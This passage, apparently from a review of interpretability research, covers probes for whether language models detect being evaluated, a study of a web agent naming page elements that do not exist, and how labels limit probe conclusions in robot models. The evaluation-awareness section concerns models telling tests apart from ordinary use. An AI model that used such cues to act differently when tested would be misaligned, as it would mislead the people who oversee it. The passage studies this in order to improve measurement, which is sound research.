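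*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a design that separates purpose from format:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Standard test questions | Real users' requests, rewritten as test questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Real users' requests |

Earlier probes usually compared the top left cell with the bottom right, so they could succeed by detecting either purpose or format. With all four cells, a probe that detects format will separate the rows and one that detects purpose will separate the columns. However, an opening line from a dialogue benchmark may contain no sign that it belongs to a test, which could explain a probe's failure on it.

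A probe's results also depend on the exact wording of the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), researchers put identical task text after several introductions that presented it as a test and several that presented it as ordinary use. Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about how evaluation awareness changes with model size, and the researchers could reproduce either conclusion by choosing different introductions. The models' ranking also depended on the prompt. Averaging over many introductions can fix this, but adding more test questions can't. A probe built from a single pair of introductions is therefore poor evidence of a general representation of being tested.

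### Web agents that name missing elements

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied situations defined by what a web page allows a visitor to do. They gave a goal, a live web page and a list of available actions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with no further training for this task. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, the agent chose an action that was not on the list. It often tried to use an element such as "Search" or "Find" that would have suited its goal but did not exist.

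A linear probe could predict these errors with an AUC of 0.80 from the activity at the end of the prompt, so the errors often start before the agent writes anything. But by that point the network has already processed the goal, the list and its own earlier actions, so the study doesn't determine whether the agent misread the list or read it correctly and settled on a plan that ignored it.

The invented names match the agent's goal, which suggests that the agent followed a plan rather than the page. But the list also influenced the errors. Corrupting the activity for the list lowered the probability of the invented word "Search" to 0.33, while corrupting the activity for the task description left it at about 0.67. Another test compared nearly identical pages by deleting the action that the agent had correctly chosen. The agent invented an action in only 38% of these cases, so it usually coped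 with the missing element.

A more direct test would train a probe to detect whether the page has a search box, using labels from the page instead of from the agent's mistakes. If the probe correctly indicated no search box when the agent tried to use one, this would be evidence that the error came after the agent read the page.

Steering against the error direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, so the two formats apparently did not share this direction. Editing selected components of the network corrected at most 8.9% of the errors, so the researchers could not trace the cause to a few parts of it.

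### What the labels measure

These studies got their labels in very different ways, which affects what each can establish:

| Study | Source of the labels | Conclusion that depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Rules applied to the simulation | The network encodes relations and subgoals |
| *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* | The simulator, including contacts that the researchers forced | The network encodes contact and not only timing |
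| Häon and colleagues | Words associated with each unit | The units stand for "slow" or "low" |
| Grant and colleagues | The robot's own recorded movements | The robot followed the recorded task |
| Taş and Wagner | Thresholds on recorded movements | Speed and acceleration are separate features |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The purpose for which someone wrote or collected the prompt | The direction stands for evaluation |
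| Aghzal and colleagues | Whether the action was on the supplied list | Hidden activity predicts invented actions |

An edit can have a measurable effect even if its label is wrong. Häon and colleagues' robot moved more slowly when they changed units labelled "slow", whether or not that label is right. Aghzal and colleagues' error labels show only that an action was missing from the list in the prompt. If their software had left a real button off that list, naming the button would have counted as an error even though it was on the page.

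The MolmoBot researchers repeated some of their analyses on recordings of real robots, using MolmoBot and two other VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. The recordings don't include the positions of objects, so the researchers used the distance to the place where the gripper eventually closed as the label, instead of the distance to the target. All three networks again encoded short and long distances in different directions.

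This substitute label depends on what the arm did later. If the arm reaches for the wrong cup, the label gives the distance to that cup. A probe could then succeed because the network represents where the hand is going, even if the network no longer represents where the correct cup is. In successful episodes the two locations are the same, so only failed grasps could show which one the network represents.
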